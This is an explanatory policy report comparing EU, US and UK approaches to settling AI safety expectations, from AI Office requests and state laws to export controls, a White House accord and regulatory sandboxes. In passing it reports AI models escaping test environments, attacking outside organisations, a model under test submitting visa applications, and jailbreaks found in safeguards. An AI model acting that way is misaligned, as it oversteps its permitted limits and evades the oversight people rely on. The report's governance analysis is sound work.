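A formal request makes it harder for a developer to hide a known fact. The developer can no longer omit an incident that it privately considers minor, and it can be penalized separately for a deliberately incomplete answer. This should help officials most with questions that have a definite answer, such as how many times a model escaped.

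Formal demands may be less useful for finding out what a company's staff think than for getting facts. The fine for a misleading answer gives lawyers a reason to remove guesses, doubts and anything else the company can't prove. An engineer might say in a meeting that the test environment always worried the team, but lawyers may cut that from a written reply. In the competition case *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission can demand facts and documents but cannot force a company to give answers that admit a breach. If the same limit applies to the AI Act, officials can ask what the safeguards were but may have to prove that those safeguards were inadequate.

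Developers may also draw different lessons from the first round. Virkkunen's account suggests that a company in close dialogue may avoid a formal request, but OpenAI and Anthropic received formal requests even after volunteering documents. This is only weak evidence that openness backfires, because their models had attacked outside organisations and officials would probably have asked about that anyway. If the AI Office explained why it found the documents insufficient, other developers would know what to include. Otherwise, they may wait for a formal request before disclosing information that could also help a plaintiff.

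Regulators can make formal demands while informal talks continue. In September, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that officials were in contact with OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to how they align and control their models. A developer might discuss planned safeguards openly in such a meeting while its lawyers prepare a careful written account of an earlier failure. Officials would have to decide whether they could use what they heard in the meeting against the company, and developers would want to know this before speaking.

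### Thirty-six people

In July 2026, Stan reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Other parts of the office, which work on AI policy and innovation, also deal with developers, but the unit's size limits how much technical work the office can do itself. If one evaluation took six people three months, and the unit could spare twelve people from its other duties, it could complete eight evaluations a year. A handful of large developers, each releasing several models a year, could easily produce more models than that.

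A small unit also has less time for dialogue, because the staff who understand a developer's safety framework well enough to discuss it are also needed to check the developer's answers to a formal request. If a serious incident occupies them for two months, another developer may wait that long for advice on what "adequate" testing means. Persuasion is usually cheaper than a contested case, as Ayres and Braithwaite argued, but it still requires an official who can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

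The office can get help from outside. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, and the Scientific Panel has already helped write questions. Mätzler adds that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. It has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. These channels may reveal problems that developers did not disclose, but staff still have to read the submissions and decide which to follow up.

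Several critics want the Commission to use more of its powers. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has criticised the Commission's enforcement of the Act and said that companies are not doing enough to avoid losing control of their models, according to Risto Uuk's interview with Jahangir. In October, experts on the Scientific Panel warned Virkkunen that leading laboratories were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report.

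In November, three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, joined them. Uuk reports that they want the Commission to follow its requests with "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers say about their computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on the developers' own declarations.

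Demanding verification is easier to defend at this stage than demanding every penalty. The Commission has published no finding that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the Act, and a rushed fine over a laboratory escape could lead to a court ruling that narrows the Commission's powers for years. Evaluating a model already on the market would avoid most of that dispute and show developers that officials can check their answers, but it would also occupy much of a 36-person unit.

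## How are safety expectations settled in the United States and the United Kingdom?

The EU's AI Office can demand documents from a developer, test its models and have it fined under one statute. No American or British agency has that combination of powers over AI safety. In the United States, a developer may have to satisfy a state attorney general, national security officials and a White House task force, all working from different texts. In the United Kingdom, government scientists test many of the same companies' models but have no rule to enforce.

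| | Who interprets first | On what authority | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer, in its safety framework | State statute; the attorney general can sue | The framework and any lawsuit |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The developer, then a new state office | State statute; the office can make rules | The office's rules and what developers have to publish |
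| Federal access before release | The director of the National Security Agency | Executive order, with export controls in the background | Very little, since the framework is secret |
| White House accord | The company, then its auditor | A voluntary pledge | The pledges and their deadlines |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute's testers, though the developer decides what to release | Voluntary agreements | Some test results and research |

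### California lets the developer go first

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer must publish its own safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). The framework must cover subjects listed in the statute, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the use of outside evaluators, and the risks of models that the company uses only internally.

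The developer describes its own approach to each subject. For instance, the legislature's summary of *SB 53* refers to how a developer "approaches" incorporating national standards, which leaves room to adopt few of them. The definition of catastrophic risk is more specific about scale, requiring more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But the risk must also be "foreseeable and material", and the developer is the first to judge whether it is.

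Suppose a company's framework promises to test whether a model can help with biological weapons before every "major release". The company then gives an existing model new tools, calls the change minor and skips the tests. California's attorney general could argue that the update was major and that the company therefore broke its own framework, though he could not penalise it for making a weak promise. If the company had defined a major release as any model that can use new tools, there would be little to argue about, but it would have given up some freedom to decide which updates need tests.

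The attorney general can also question a failure to update a framework, missing disclosures and unreported safety incidents, which Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* gives as examples of possible violations. The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that honestly misread its own framework may have a defence to the charge of misleading people, though not necessarily to the charge of breaking the framework.

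A developer may also lower its standards. If it changes its framework materially, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. An official can object if the justification is missing, but the statute sets no test for whether a justification is adequate.

Another agency, the Office of Emergency Services, collects much of the information. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, describes the office's job as setting up ways for companies to report critical safety incidents and submit assessments of catastrophic risk. The office cannot sue a developer. The attorney general can, and is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but can act only through the courts. Neither has general power to write rules about what a good framework contains. A developer can therefore ask whether its framework is adequate, but it may get no firm answer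 until a judge gives one.

### New York adds a rulemaker

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators had agreed to amend it, and Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

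The amendments brought New York's RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53, though that may not make it less vague. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York adopted California's revenue threshold for large developers. New York also cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The more useful answer to Hochul's complaint is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the act gives this office rulemaking authority. The department supervises banks and insurers, and in 2017 it issued detailed cybersecurity rules for them. A New York agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and accept comments on it. Developers would then have to argue in writing for their preferred reading of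 an open term, and a university or a rival could reply.

New York's rules could also influence how companies comply in California. A developer is unlikely to want two safety frameworks for the same model, so if the new office specifies what an adequate risk assessment contains, most developers will probably include it in the document they publish for both states. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* notes that the office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for reporting incidents.

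Federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, could undo all of this. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration needs Congress or the courts. By June 2026 it had made limited progress with both. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported that a bipartisan discussion draft would temporarily preempt certain state AI laws, and that the Justice Department had joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado law has a different purpose from SB 53, so a victory for xAI might not affect safety frameworks.

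As a compromise, OpenAI has proposed that Congress write several state laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The company also wants to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates advanced models. Such a law might word the duties much as the states do, but federal officials would decide what they meant.

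### Federal access under a secret threshold

The US federal government's method relies on early access to models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be at cyber operations to count as covered, using classified tests.

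A developer can ask officials whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with officials to choose these partners, which are the first outside companies to get the model and may get it before the public does.

The government already had a narrower arrangement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release but did not require it to tell the public about its tests. The research service warns that the new framework could miss models if major developers decline to take part or if officials define "covered" narrowly.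 It adds that participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' design, their training data and their own attempts to break the models' safeguards.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. According to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, only participating companies would see the details, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Newcomers to London's AIM market could ask an adviser about the unwritten 10% rule, but a start-up has to approach the US government to learn the federal threshold and whether the framework applies to it.

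### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter requiring it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

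The dispute was about how well a model's safeguards have to work. Fable 5 had safeguards against misuse for hacking, but testers had found a "jailbreak", or a way around them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon possible and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

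Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company said the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

Anthropic also offered its own standard, which distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which work in specific circumstances, from universal ones, which remove the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. No tester had found a universal jailbreak in Fable 5, and Anthropic thought no developer could yet prevent every narrow one. It argued that if a single narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new model. This argument is strong if the jailbreak was as trivial as Anthropic said, but a narrow jailbreak could still be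 dangerous if the one task it allows is an attack on a power grid. The letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, so outsiders could not tell whether the jailbreak was trivial or dangerous.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought Commerce was probably relying on its export regulations, which let it send a company an "is informed" letter imposing a licence requirement immediately, without public comment. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The regulations fit model weights best, because a copy of the weights is technology that someone could send abroad. But most of Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They send requests to the company's servers, and export controls have not traditionally covered remote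 use of software. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote use.

Anthropic complied and negotiated. By late June the government had let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers began to regain access the next day. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government.

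Under great pressure, the two sides had privately reached a working understanding of how safe Fable 5 had to be. Other developers knew that a company could lose its newest models for 18 days because of a jailbreak, but they had much less information about which jailbreaks would lead to that.

### Has the government created a licence?

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies instead of the public. Quartz (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked for the staggered release.

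Accounts of the government's role differ slightly. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the partners, and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff much the same in a memo. If officials could reject a partner, they were deciding who could use the model rather than just being kept informed.

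Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now runs a licensing system in all but name, most fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together the steps let the president determine the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In his view, the action against Anthropic serves as a threat to every other developer, so OpenAI's agreement two weeks later was voluntary only in a formal sense. His article for the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), adds that because the framework is secret, outsiders don't know which models it covers or who may read it.

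The administration denies that companies need its permission to release models. After reports that OpenAI had received a "green light" for a full release in July, a White House official said, "No such permission is required or granted." Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes the official as saying that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". The official also said that the June order bars mandatory licensing.

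The text of the order is a little weaker than that. It provides only that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a licensing requirement, which leaves Commerce's separate powers over exports intact. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not have created a mandatory scheme without authority from a statute. This supports the official's account of the law but does not answer Conner's argument, which is about what companies have to do in practice.

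Conner's description fits Anthropic's case best. If Commerce sent an "is informed" letter, as Rozenshtein supposes, Anthropic literally faced a licence requirement. OpenAI could legally have refused a request, but few boards would have advised it to do so two weeks after a rival had lost its two best products. In June 2026, the government therefore had something close to a veto over models with strong hacking abilities. Two cases within a month are not enough to show that it would use that veto for other dangers or against smaller companies.

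Ordinary licensing would in some ways be easier on developers. An aircraft manufacturer can read the standards for a certificate, knows which office decides, and can challenge a refusal. Developers have few of these protections under the federal arrangement. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter called it a "shadow AI policy" that shapes the industry without spelling out the rules.

Anthropic and the critics are closer to the government on substance than this suggests. Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. Conner thinks the president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, with disclosure to Congress and court review. Both objected mainly to how officials had made the decision.

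### The White House accord

The administration's next step was more public and less forceful. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The administration's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, deals with the companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The task force soon went beyond the text of the accord. Its first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By mid-October the task force had told laboratories to report such behaviour and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated"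 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The accord originally had no deadlines. Leaders of the task force and the companies set them together on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls. In a softer promise, it also aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then to review compliance.

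Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the standards among each company's commitments. The list names no government agency or standards body as their author. The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own standards, though "minimum" suggests a baseline that all six share.

Auditors can't easily compare companies that each write their own standard. Suppose one company's standard forbids internet connections during tests of an agent that can hack, and another's only requires staff to log them. An auditor could truthfully report that both companies met their standards, although one accepts far more risk. If the six companies wrote one standard together, auditors could compare them, but the companies would come closer to the kind of coordination that the plaintiffs in *Buist* call an illegal agreement.

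The deadlines do not cover when the auditors must finish. Stan describes the pledges as voluntary, and the accord itself contains no penalty. Companies may still face penalties under other law, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that advertised an outside audit it never commissioned would be an obvious target. Andrew Ferguson, who heads the commission, is also a vice-chair of the task force, so he would know exactly what each company had promised. However, he might be reluctant to sue a company for breaking a promise he had helped negotiate.

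The accord may not stay voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force, and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Officials who later drafted a binding rule would probably start from companies' existing standards. A company that expects this has a reason to avoid writing demanding standards.

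### Testing without enforcement in the United Kingdom

The UK set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government paper that launched it, stated that the institute was not a regulator. Its staff test models and give advice, but the developer remains responsible for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

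The institute relies on agreements with companies. Britain's 2025 memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, for example, is voluntary and not legally binding. In a typical test, the developer gives the institute access to a model before release, sometimes with its safeguards removed. Staff try to get the model to help with biological or chemical weapons, measure how well it can hack, and attack the safeguards to see how long they hold. They tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides what to fix.

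These tests can influence what counts as good practice even though they aren't binding. If the institute shows that a safeguard fails within an hour, the developer will find it harder to convince the AI Office or a Californian judge that the safeguard was adequate. But the institute does not certify models as safe, so a developer can't use a test as a defence. In June 2026, for example, Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access even though the institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch.

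The institute publishes more than the NSA, but less than an outside researcher would want. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) drew on tests of more than 30 models since 2023. The testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they attacked, though breaking the best-protected ones now took hours instead of minutes. The report describes industry-wide trends, which helps regulators decide what "state of the art" safeguards can do, but readers cannot use it to rank the companies.

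The strongest evidence that the lack of penalties gets the institute better access comes from accounts the companies published in September 2025. OpenAI said it had given British testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without the usual refusals, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. The testers sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Anthropic wrote that government testers had found a universal jailbreak that led it to restructure its safeguards. A company that expected a fine for each weakness might have shared much less.

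The institute's early experience suggests the opposite. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers backed government testing of models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of them had still not given the institute access to their models before release. The institute had no power to impose penalties then either. Companies probably became more cooperative because the institute hired specialists who could find flaws they had missed. They may also have hoped that cooperating would make new legislation less likely.

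No one can separate these causes without comparing the institute to a similar one that can impose penalties. The EU may provide that comparison, since the Commission can now compel access, but it has not yet published the results of an evaluation it ordered. For now, the British evidence shows that an agency can get deep access without penalties when a company wants its help. It is much weaker evidence about companies with something to hide, because they can decline.

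British access also depends on the US government. The June directive applied to every foreign national inside or outside the United States, which on its face included the institute's staff. Conner lists as an open question whether the secret federal framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American developer might be unable to show a new model to British testers even if it wanted to.

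### Did companies keep their earlier promises?

The accord and the British agreements both depend on companies doing what they said they would do. The best evidence on whether companies do so comes from eight commitments that seven of them made to the Biden White House in July 2023. These included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights, and reporting publicly on what models can and can't do. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple followed in 2024.

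Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They broke the eight commitments into more specific criteria and checked each company's public disclosures against them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

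The method measures what companies have disclosed, which may differ from what they have done. A company with excellent security scores zero if it publishes nothing about it, and companies have good reasons to say little about security. The 11 companies that scored zero may therefore have protected their model weights, but two years after they promised to, the public could not check whether they had.

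The wording of the commitments makes the scores harder to interpret. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) states that commitments mentioning particular models apply only to models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that never built such a model could argue that parts of the text did not apply to it. The companies also intended the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. Since January 2026, a company could claim that SB 53 had ended some of its promises. An opponent could reply that a state law with a narrower purpose had not replaced them, and nobody has the job of settling that dispute.

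The same difficulty arose over the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking them. Google had made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available to the public in March but published details of its safety tests only weeks later. The company replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent safety checks, including by the institute. It had labelled the March version "experimental", which raised the question of whether it counted as a release. The label made little difference to people already using the model, but the commitments set no deadline for a safety report and gave no one the authority to decide whether the March version was a release.

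The dated pledges in the 2026 accord are easier to check than most of the 2023 commitments. By New Year's Day, anyone can ask a company to name its auditor. It is harder to tell whether the auditor has enough access to find a serious problem, and under the accord the company will be the first to judge that.

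## How can a firm test its reading of a rule before facing enforcement?

A company that judges its own compliance, as the signatories of the White House accord do, may not learn that it misread a rule until somebody objects. Regulators offer several ways to find out sooner. A firm can try its product under supervision in a regulatory sandbox, ask officials to state that they do not plan to take action, discuss its evidence with them before applying for approval, or help test a draft rule or form. How much the firm can rely on the answer varies greatly.

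| Tool | What the firm submits | What it gets back | How far it can rely on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox under the EU AI Act | An application, then a plan agreed with the regulator | Advice, written proof and an exit report | No fines under the Act if it follows the plan and the advice in good faith, but people it harms can sue |
| No-action letter | The facts and a legal argument | A statement that staff do not intend to seek enforcement | Only for the facts described and only against that agency, which can withdraw the letter |
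| US pre-submission meeting | A device description, planned tests and questions | Written feedback and, if it wants one, a meeting | Officials intend to keep to their advice unless the facts or the science change |
| US pre-agreed change plan | Future changes, with tests and pass marks | Authorisation together with the device | It can make the listed changes without a new application |
| Trial of a draft rule or template | Its experience of using the draft | A chance to influence the final text | Not at all |

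### Inside an AI Act sandbox

Sandboxes began in British financial regulation in 2016, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The AI Act requires every EU member state to set one up or join another country's. These sandboxes are for AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and mainly those the Act calls "high-risk" because they affect people's safety or rights. A developer that wants to know whether it has given outside evaluators "adequate" time with a general-purpose model has to ask the AI Office instead.

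A start-up that has built software to rank job applicants may not know whether training data from three large employers is "sufficiently representative", as the Act requires. It can apply to the national authority, either alone or with an employer that plans to use the software. The European Commission's *Article 58* gives the authority three months to decide.

If the authority accepts, it and the start-up agree on a sandbox plan that sets out the objectives, conditions, timeframe and methods. The start-up then tests the software while officials advise it on what the Act requires. The officials may let the employer try the software on real applicants, with agreed safeguards. They can stop the test if they find a serious risk that nobody can reduce. A data protection authority takes part if the test uses personal data. Small firms pay nothing except, in some cases, exceptional costs.

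At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the start-up did and what both sides learned. If the start-up asks, the authority also provides written proof of the successful activities. Article 57 of the amended Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires other officials and certifiers to take these documents "positively into account". This should speed up "to a reasonable extent" the conformity assessment, in which a developer shows that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.

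CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes* reports that under the draft rules the documents would not count as a declaration of conformity. If a certifier later decided that data from three employers were too narrow, the start-up could present the exit report but could not insist that the matter was closed.

The relief from fines is firmer. Authorities cannot fine a participant for infringing the Act if it keeps to the plan and the terms of participation, and follows the authorities' guidance in good faith. The relief extends to other laws if the officials responsible for them were actively involved and gave guidance. A firm that also wants relief from fines under data protection law therefore has a reason to involve the data protection authority, even though the firm would be showing its data to another body that can punish it.

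Article 57(12) makes "providers and prospective providers" liable for damage, but it grants relief from fines only if "prospective providers" behave properly. A firm that enters the sandbox to modify a product it already sells would have to argue that it is a prospective provider of the new version. The clause does not mention the employer, although deployers also have duties under the Act.

Participants also remain liable to third parties. If the software wrongly rejects an older applicant during the test, that person can sue for discrimination as if there were no sandbox. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to speak, relief from fines would reduce the expected fine, p1F1, from €30 million to zero. The expected loss from outsiders below which the firm would speak would therefore rise from €10 million to €40 million. The sandbox does less to reduce that loss, although it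 does restrict access to the exit report. The Commission and the AI Board can read the report only if the firm agrees, and it can be published only if both the firm and the authority consent.

Some sandboxes in other fields suspend a rule during the test, but the AI Act does not expressly allow this. In a report for FARI, a Brussels research institute, Nathan Genicot writes that the flexibility comes from limited sanctions instead. So the start-up still has to obey the rule on representative data but will not be fined for an honest mistake. EU governments may be moving towards looser arrangements elsewhere. In September 2026 the Commission proposed non-binding common principles for sandboxes in all fields. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, called this a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Member states agreed on the principles in December, and the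 Council noted that temporary exemptions can apply within a sandbox (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026).

### One sandbox for 27 countries

Only one of the 27 member states had a national sandbox in operation in May 2026, three months before the original deadline, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). Legislators moved the deadline to August 2027.

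Marcelin identifies the one sandbox as Spain's, which opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. Other counts are higher. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) describes Denmark's as operational, and Cullen International (2024) listed regulatory sandboxes in Denmark, France, Germany, Portugal, Spain, Sweden and the UK. The Danish scheme concerns data protection law, so a firm could get a good answer about personal data there without learning anything about its high-risk duties. Germany has practised with a simulated sandbox, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page from its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

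Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, identifies three obstacles for sandboxes: capacity, coordination and attractiveness to firms. Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin and a member of Ireland's AI Advisory Council, points out that the authorities have to encourage innovation, explain the Act, supervise firms and punish them. The Act covers fundamental rights as well as product safety, so an official advising on hiring software needs to understand both statistics and discrimination law. Sandboxes use a lot of staff time and directly help only the few firms they admit.

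The 27 national authorities may interpret the same text differently. Ahern warns of "sandbox arbitrage", in which firms choose the country with the most convenient interpretation. The Act requires every member state to give the same legal effect to participation in another state's sandbox. This spares firms from repeating the process in each country, but it also makes arbitrage more rewarding, because a favourable exit report from a lenient authority would count in every member state.

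Firms may also decide that a sandbox is not worth the trouble. Participants have to show officials confidential material, get no exemption from the rules, and don't gain the presumption of compliance that comes with following a harmonised standard. A firm that follows a standard also doesn't have to discuss its doubts with an official.

Ahern's argument is based on the text of the Act, research on financial sandboxes and public information about national plans as of June 2025. It explains why firms might stay away but does not measure how many did. Spain's 12 participants suggest that some firms want the advice even on these terms. They entered before any of the standards were available, so demand could fall as more standards are published.

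### What the British results can prove

The Future of Life Institute reports that firms that completed successful tests in the sandbox of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the FSA's successors, received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. It also reports that the sandbox cut the average time to authorisation by 40%.

Selection could explain much of the first figure. The FCA accepted 50 of the 146 applications for its first two rounds, and it looked for real innovation, a benefit to consumers and readiness to test. Investors look for many of the same qualities. Suppose a sandbox has no effect on fundraising, and strong start-ups raise £10 million each while weak ones raise £1 million. If the sandbox admitted the strong firms and rejected the weak ones, its graduates would still raise ten times as much as the others.

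*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli et al., 2024) makes a better comparison by using the fact that firms entered the British sandbox at different times. It estimates that entry raised the capital a firm obtained by 15% and its probability of raising any by 50%. This method reduces selection bias, though firms may still have applied just when their prospects were improving. The estimated effect is far smaller than the comparison with peers suggests.

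Faster authorisation is harder to interpret. A firm in the sandbox has a case officer who knows its product, and that extra attention might speed up authorisation even if the rule is no clearer to anyone else. Ahern notes that there is little empirical research on whether sandboxes work and that policymakers report mixed results on competition. Investment is also weak evidence of compliance, because an investor may value the regulator's apparent approval without knowing whether the firm understood the rule.

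### A no-action letter for an AI lender

A firm that does not need months of supervised testing may prefer to request a no-action letter. The firm describes its plan, explains why it thinks the plan is lawful or where the law is unclear, and asks the agency's staff to say that they do not intend to recommend enforcement. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission have issued such letters for decades. The staff usually avoid deciding what the law means, and their view does not bind courts or private plaintiffs.

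Upstart, an American lending platform, obtained a no-action letter in September 2017 for an AI system that used applicants' education and job history as well as the usual credit record. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and a model can disadvantage a racial group even if race is not one of its inputs. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that its staff had no present intention of taking action against Upstart under that act. In return, Upstart agreed to report on its lending decisions and on how it tested them.

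In 2019 the bureau published results from Upstart's tests. The company's model approved 27% more applicants than a hypothetical traditional model, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. The figures do not show how Upstart's loans compared with those of another lender. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, calculated that a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would pay about $3,500 more for a $30,000 loan than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. A model can approve more people overall and still treat one group worse, and the no-action letter did not settle whether that was unlawful.

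The bureau renewed the letter in 2020. Two years later, Upstart wanted to add many new variables to its model, but the letter's terms required it to wait for the bureau to review them. Upstart asked the bureau to end the letter early, giving up its protection so that it could change the model sooner, and the bureau agreed. Many AI developers would face the same choice because they update their models so often.

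The AI Act has no equivalent letter. Firms can ask for non-binding guidance through a single online platform, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page refers them to its AI Act Service Desk. A reply may help a small firm that can't afford a lawyer, but it doesn't protect the firm from a fine if an enforcement official disagrees.

### Asking the FDA before applying

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise most medical devices that use AI before companies can sell them. A company can use a procedure called a pre-submission to ask the FDA in advance what evidence will be good enough. The company sends a description of the device and its intended use, its planned studies and a few specific questions. A maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans might ask whether 400 scans from four hospitals would be enough to test it.

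The FDA aims to send written feedback within 70 days and to hold any meeting within 75. The company drafts the minutes and the FDA can correct them, which gives both sides a record of what officials said. The service is free. Officials do not review the study's data at this stage or promise to authorise the device, but the FDA says in its guidance that it intends to keep to its feedback unless the company changes its plans or important new safety questions arise. If officials accept the 400 scans and the company then uses scans from one hospital instead of four, it can no longer rely on their answer.

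This arrangement suits a frank exchange better than a call to an agency that only punishes. The company will soon have to show the FDA its evidence anyway, so it loses little by asking candidly, and an official who answers carelessly may have to deal with a poor application later. The arrangement would be harder to reproduce in California, where developers can release a model without applying to the attorney general for approval.

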